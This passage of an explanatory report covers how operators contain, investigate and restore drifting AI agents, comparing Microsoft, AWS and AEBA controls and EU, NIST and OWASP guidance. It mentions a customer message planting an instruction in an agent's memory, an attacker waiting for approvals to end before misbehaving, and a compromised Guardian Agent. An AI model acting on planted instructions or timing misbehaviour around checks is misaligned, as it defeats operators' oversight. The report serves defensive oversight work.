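AWS recommends that several people authorise a restoration, so that one person in a hurry can't restart a dangerous agent. Ideally, one approver would understand the agent's work and another would not be responsible for keeping it running. A second approver adds little protection if both rely on the same dashboard.

Investigators need to know what caused the alarm. AEBA requires operators to record and sign every change of code, model or software dependency. If an agent's behaviour shifts suddenly straight after a signed model update, the update probably explains the shift, although the record doesn't prove that the update was safe. A sudden shift without any recorded change is more suspicious. AEBA also numbers an agent's events and links each one to the previous event cryptographically, so they can tell whether records are missing.

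Before restarting the agent, the retailer should replace any credential an attacker might have copied and confirm that the model, prompt and tools match approved versions. It also has to inspect the agent's stored memory. If a customer's message planted an instruction there, the agent could act on it again with its new credentials. Restoring the memory from a copy made before the drift began is safer than searching it for suspicious text, although the agent will lose anything useful it learned since then.

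The retailer could then restore authority in stages, starting with look-ups and emails. But good behaviour at that stage would be little evidence of how the agent would handle refunds. Without refunds, the agent's usual mix of calls becomes 87.5% look-ups and 12.5% emails. CUSUM's score then falls by an average of 0.084 per call, compared with 0.023 for a healthy agent with all its tools, so the restricted agent would look healthier than it did with full access.

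A better test is to let the agent propose refunds and have staff approve them. If 300 consecutive proposals were correct, the retailer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such proposals were wrong. The agent would make 300 proposals in less than four hours at its normal rate, but a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need five hours. The test wouldn't rule out an attacker who waited for the approvals to end, so the retailer should keep a low limit on refunds for a while afterwards.

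### What current systems do automatically

Once an administrator turns on Microsoft's blocking policy, Entra automatically refuses new tokens to high-risk agents, but an administrator may have to end an agent's existing sessions separately. AdminDroid's *block high risk agents using identity protection* describes an option to terminate all of these sessions immediately, which an administrator has to select after reviewing the report.

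Other parts of Microsoft's software only raise alerts. In Purview, its data-protection product, Microsoft automatically deploys a "Risky Agents" policy that raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds. Google's detector also reports findings without revoking anything.

Automatic controls can also lapse. In *transition agent security to agent 365*, Microsoft warned customers that their existing blocking rules for Agent 365, its system for managing agents, would stop blocking on 1 July 2026. Administrators had to define new rules on a settings page that became available the same day, so anyone who missed the notice would have lost the protection. AWS's advice to test the whole containment procedure every quarter would catch this kind of failure, but possibly not until three months after it began.

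Microsoft announced a more gradual system in October. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presents it as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription, and Project Perception, a security system that uses AI agents. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes a risk score that rises as an agent departs from what its user or organisation intended. The agent might first be limited to read access. The system can then hold higher-impact actions for human approval, and at the highest risk it isolates or stops the agent.

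Under the same system, an agent receives only the permissions it needs for a task and loses them when the task ends. Guardian Agents investigate changes in the risk score and can recommend containment or apply it themselves, while people set the policies and approval rules. The monitoring runs outside the monitored agent's sandbox, so a compromised agent can't switch it off. But a compromised Guardian Agent might be able to disable healthy agents across a company, so operators will need a way to revoke its authority too.

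Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) cites a GeekWire report that these controls were in private preview in October and that Microsoft planned to make them more widely available at its November conference. Neither Riley nor Digital Matters gives figures for how often agents are wrongly halted or how long they keep their access after the score rises.

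AWS offers instructions for building a quarantine system from its products. The customer chooses measurements for each agent, sets a severity threshold and writes a rule that starts the containment procedure. The procedure then automatically takes a snapshot, applies a deny-all policy and notifies dependent workflows. AWS expects this to isolate an agent "within minutes of detection", but gives no test results.

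AEBA is at a much earlier stage. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Sharif submitted it as an individual in April 2026, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The August version expires in February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it.

AEBA's revocation procedure begins only after someone confirms that the agent is misbehaving, and the draft doesn't specify who. An outside registry then publishes a signed notice with the reason, the starting time and the events it covers. In Sharif's $5,000 payment example, the detector only recommends suspending the agent. The systems that receive the registry's notices may check them only when they evaluate an alert. Unless one of those systems controls payments, an agent could keep making payments after its records showed that its authority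 had been revoked. The draft has no procedure for lifting a revocation.

| | Trigger | Automatic steps | Steps for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | High risk rating | Refuse new tokens | Switch on the policy, end existing sessions, clear the risk rating |
| Microsoft's October 2026 controls | Rising risk score | Remove write access, hold actions for approval, isolate or stop the agent | Set policies, approve high-impact actions |
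| AWS guidance | Anomaly above a severity threshold | Take a snapshot, deny all actions, notify dependent workflows | Build and test the system, authorise restoration |
| AEBA | Confirmed misbehaviour | Extend revocation to sub-agents | Confirm the misbehaviour, act on recommended suspensions |

PowerDMARC advises running Microsoft's existing policy in report-only mode for at least a week before enforcing it. A week would probably reveal a threshold that causes one false alarm a day. But if false alarms came every three days on average, there would be a 10% chance of seeing none in that week. An operator should run a longer trial before letting the policy halt an important agent.

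### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications all call for ways to stop a misbehaving system, but none requires an operator to revoke an agent's authority just because a drift score crosses a threshold.

The AI Act's relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so an agent that approves personal loans would probably qualify. The refund agent probably wouldn't, because handling refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

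Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Ending the process may not be enough if it leaves a trade half protected. The article doesn't require the stop to be automatic.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to believe that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A high drift score could contribute to that belief, but a harmless change in the mix of loan applications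 wouldn't oblige a bank to suspend its system.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that postpones them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

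The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary framework in January 2023. Under Measure 2.4, organisations should monitor a system's behaviour in production. Under Manage 2.4, they should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and assign responsibility for doing so. A drift score alone can't show whether such an inconsistency exists. Under Manage 4.1, organisations should also plan for incident response, recovery and changes to the system.

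OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its advice is also voluntary, but it comes closest to describing drift-based revocation. For rogue agents, it recommends monitoring behaviour, quickly disabling an agent with kill switches and by revoking its credentials, and quarantining it for investigation. Before the agent returns to work, OWASP asks for fresh proof of the agent's identity and integrity, a check of the software it depends on, and a person's approval.
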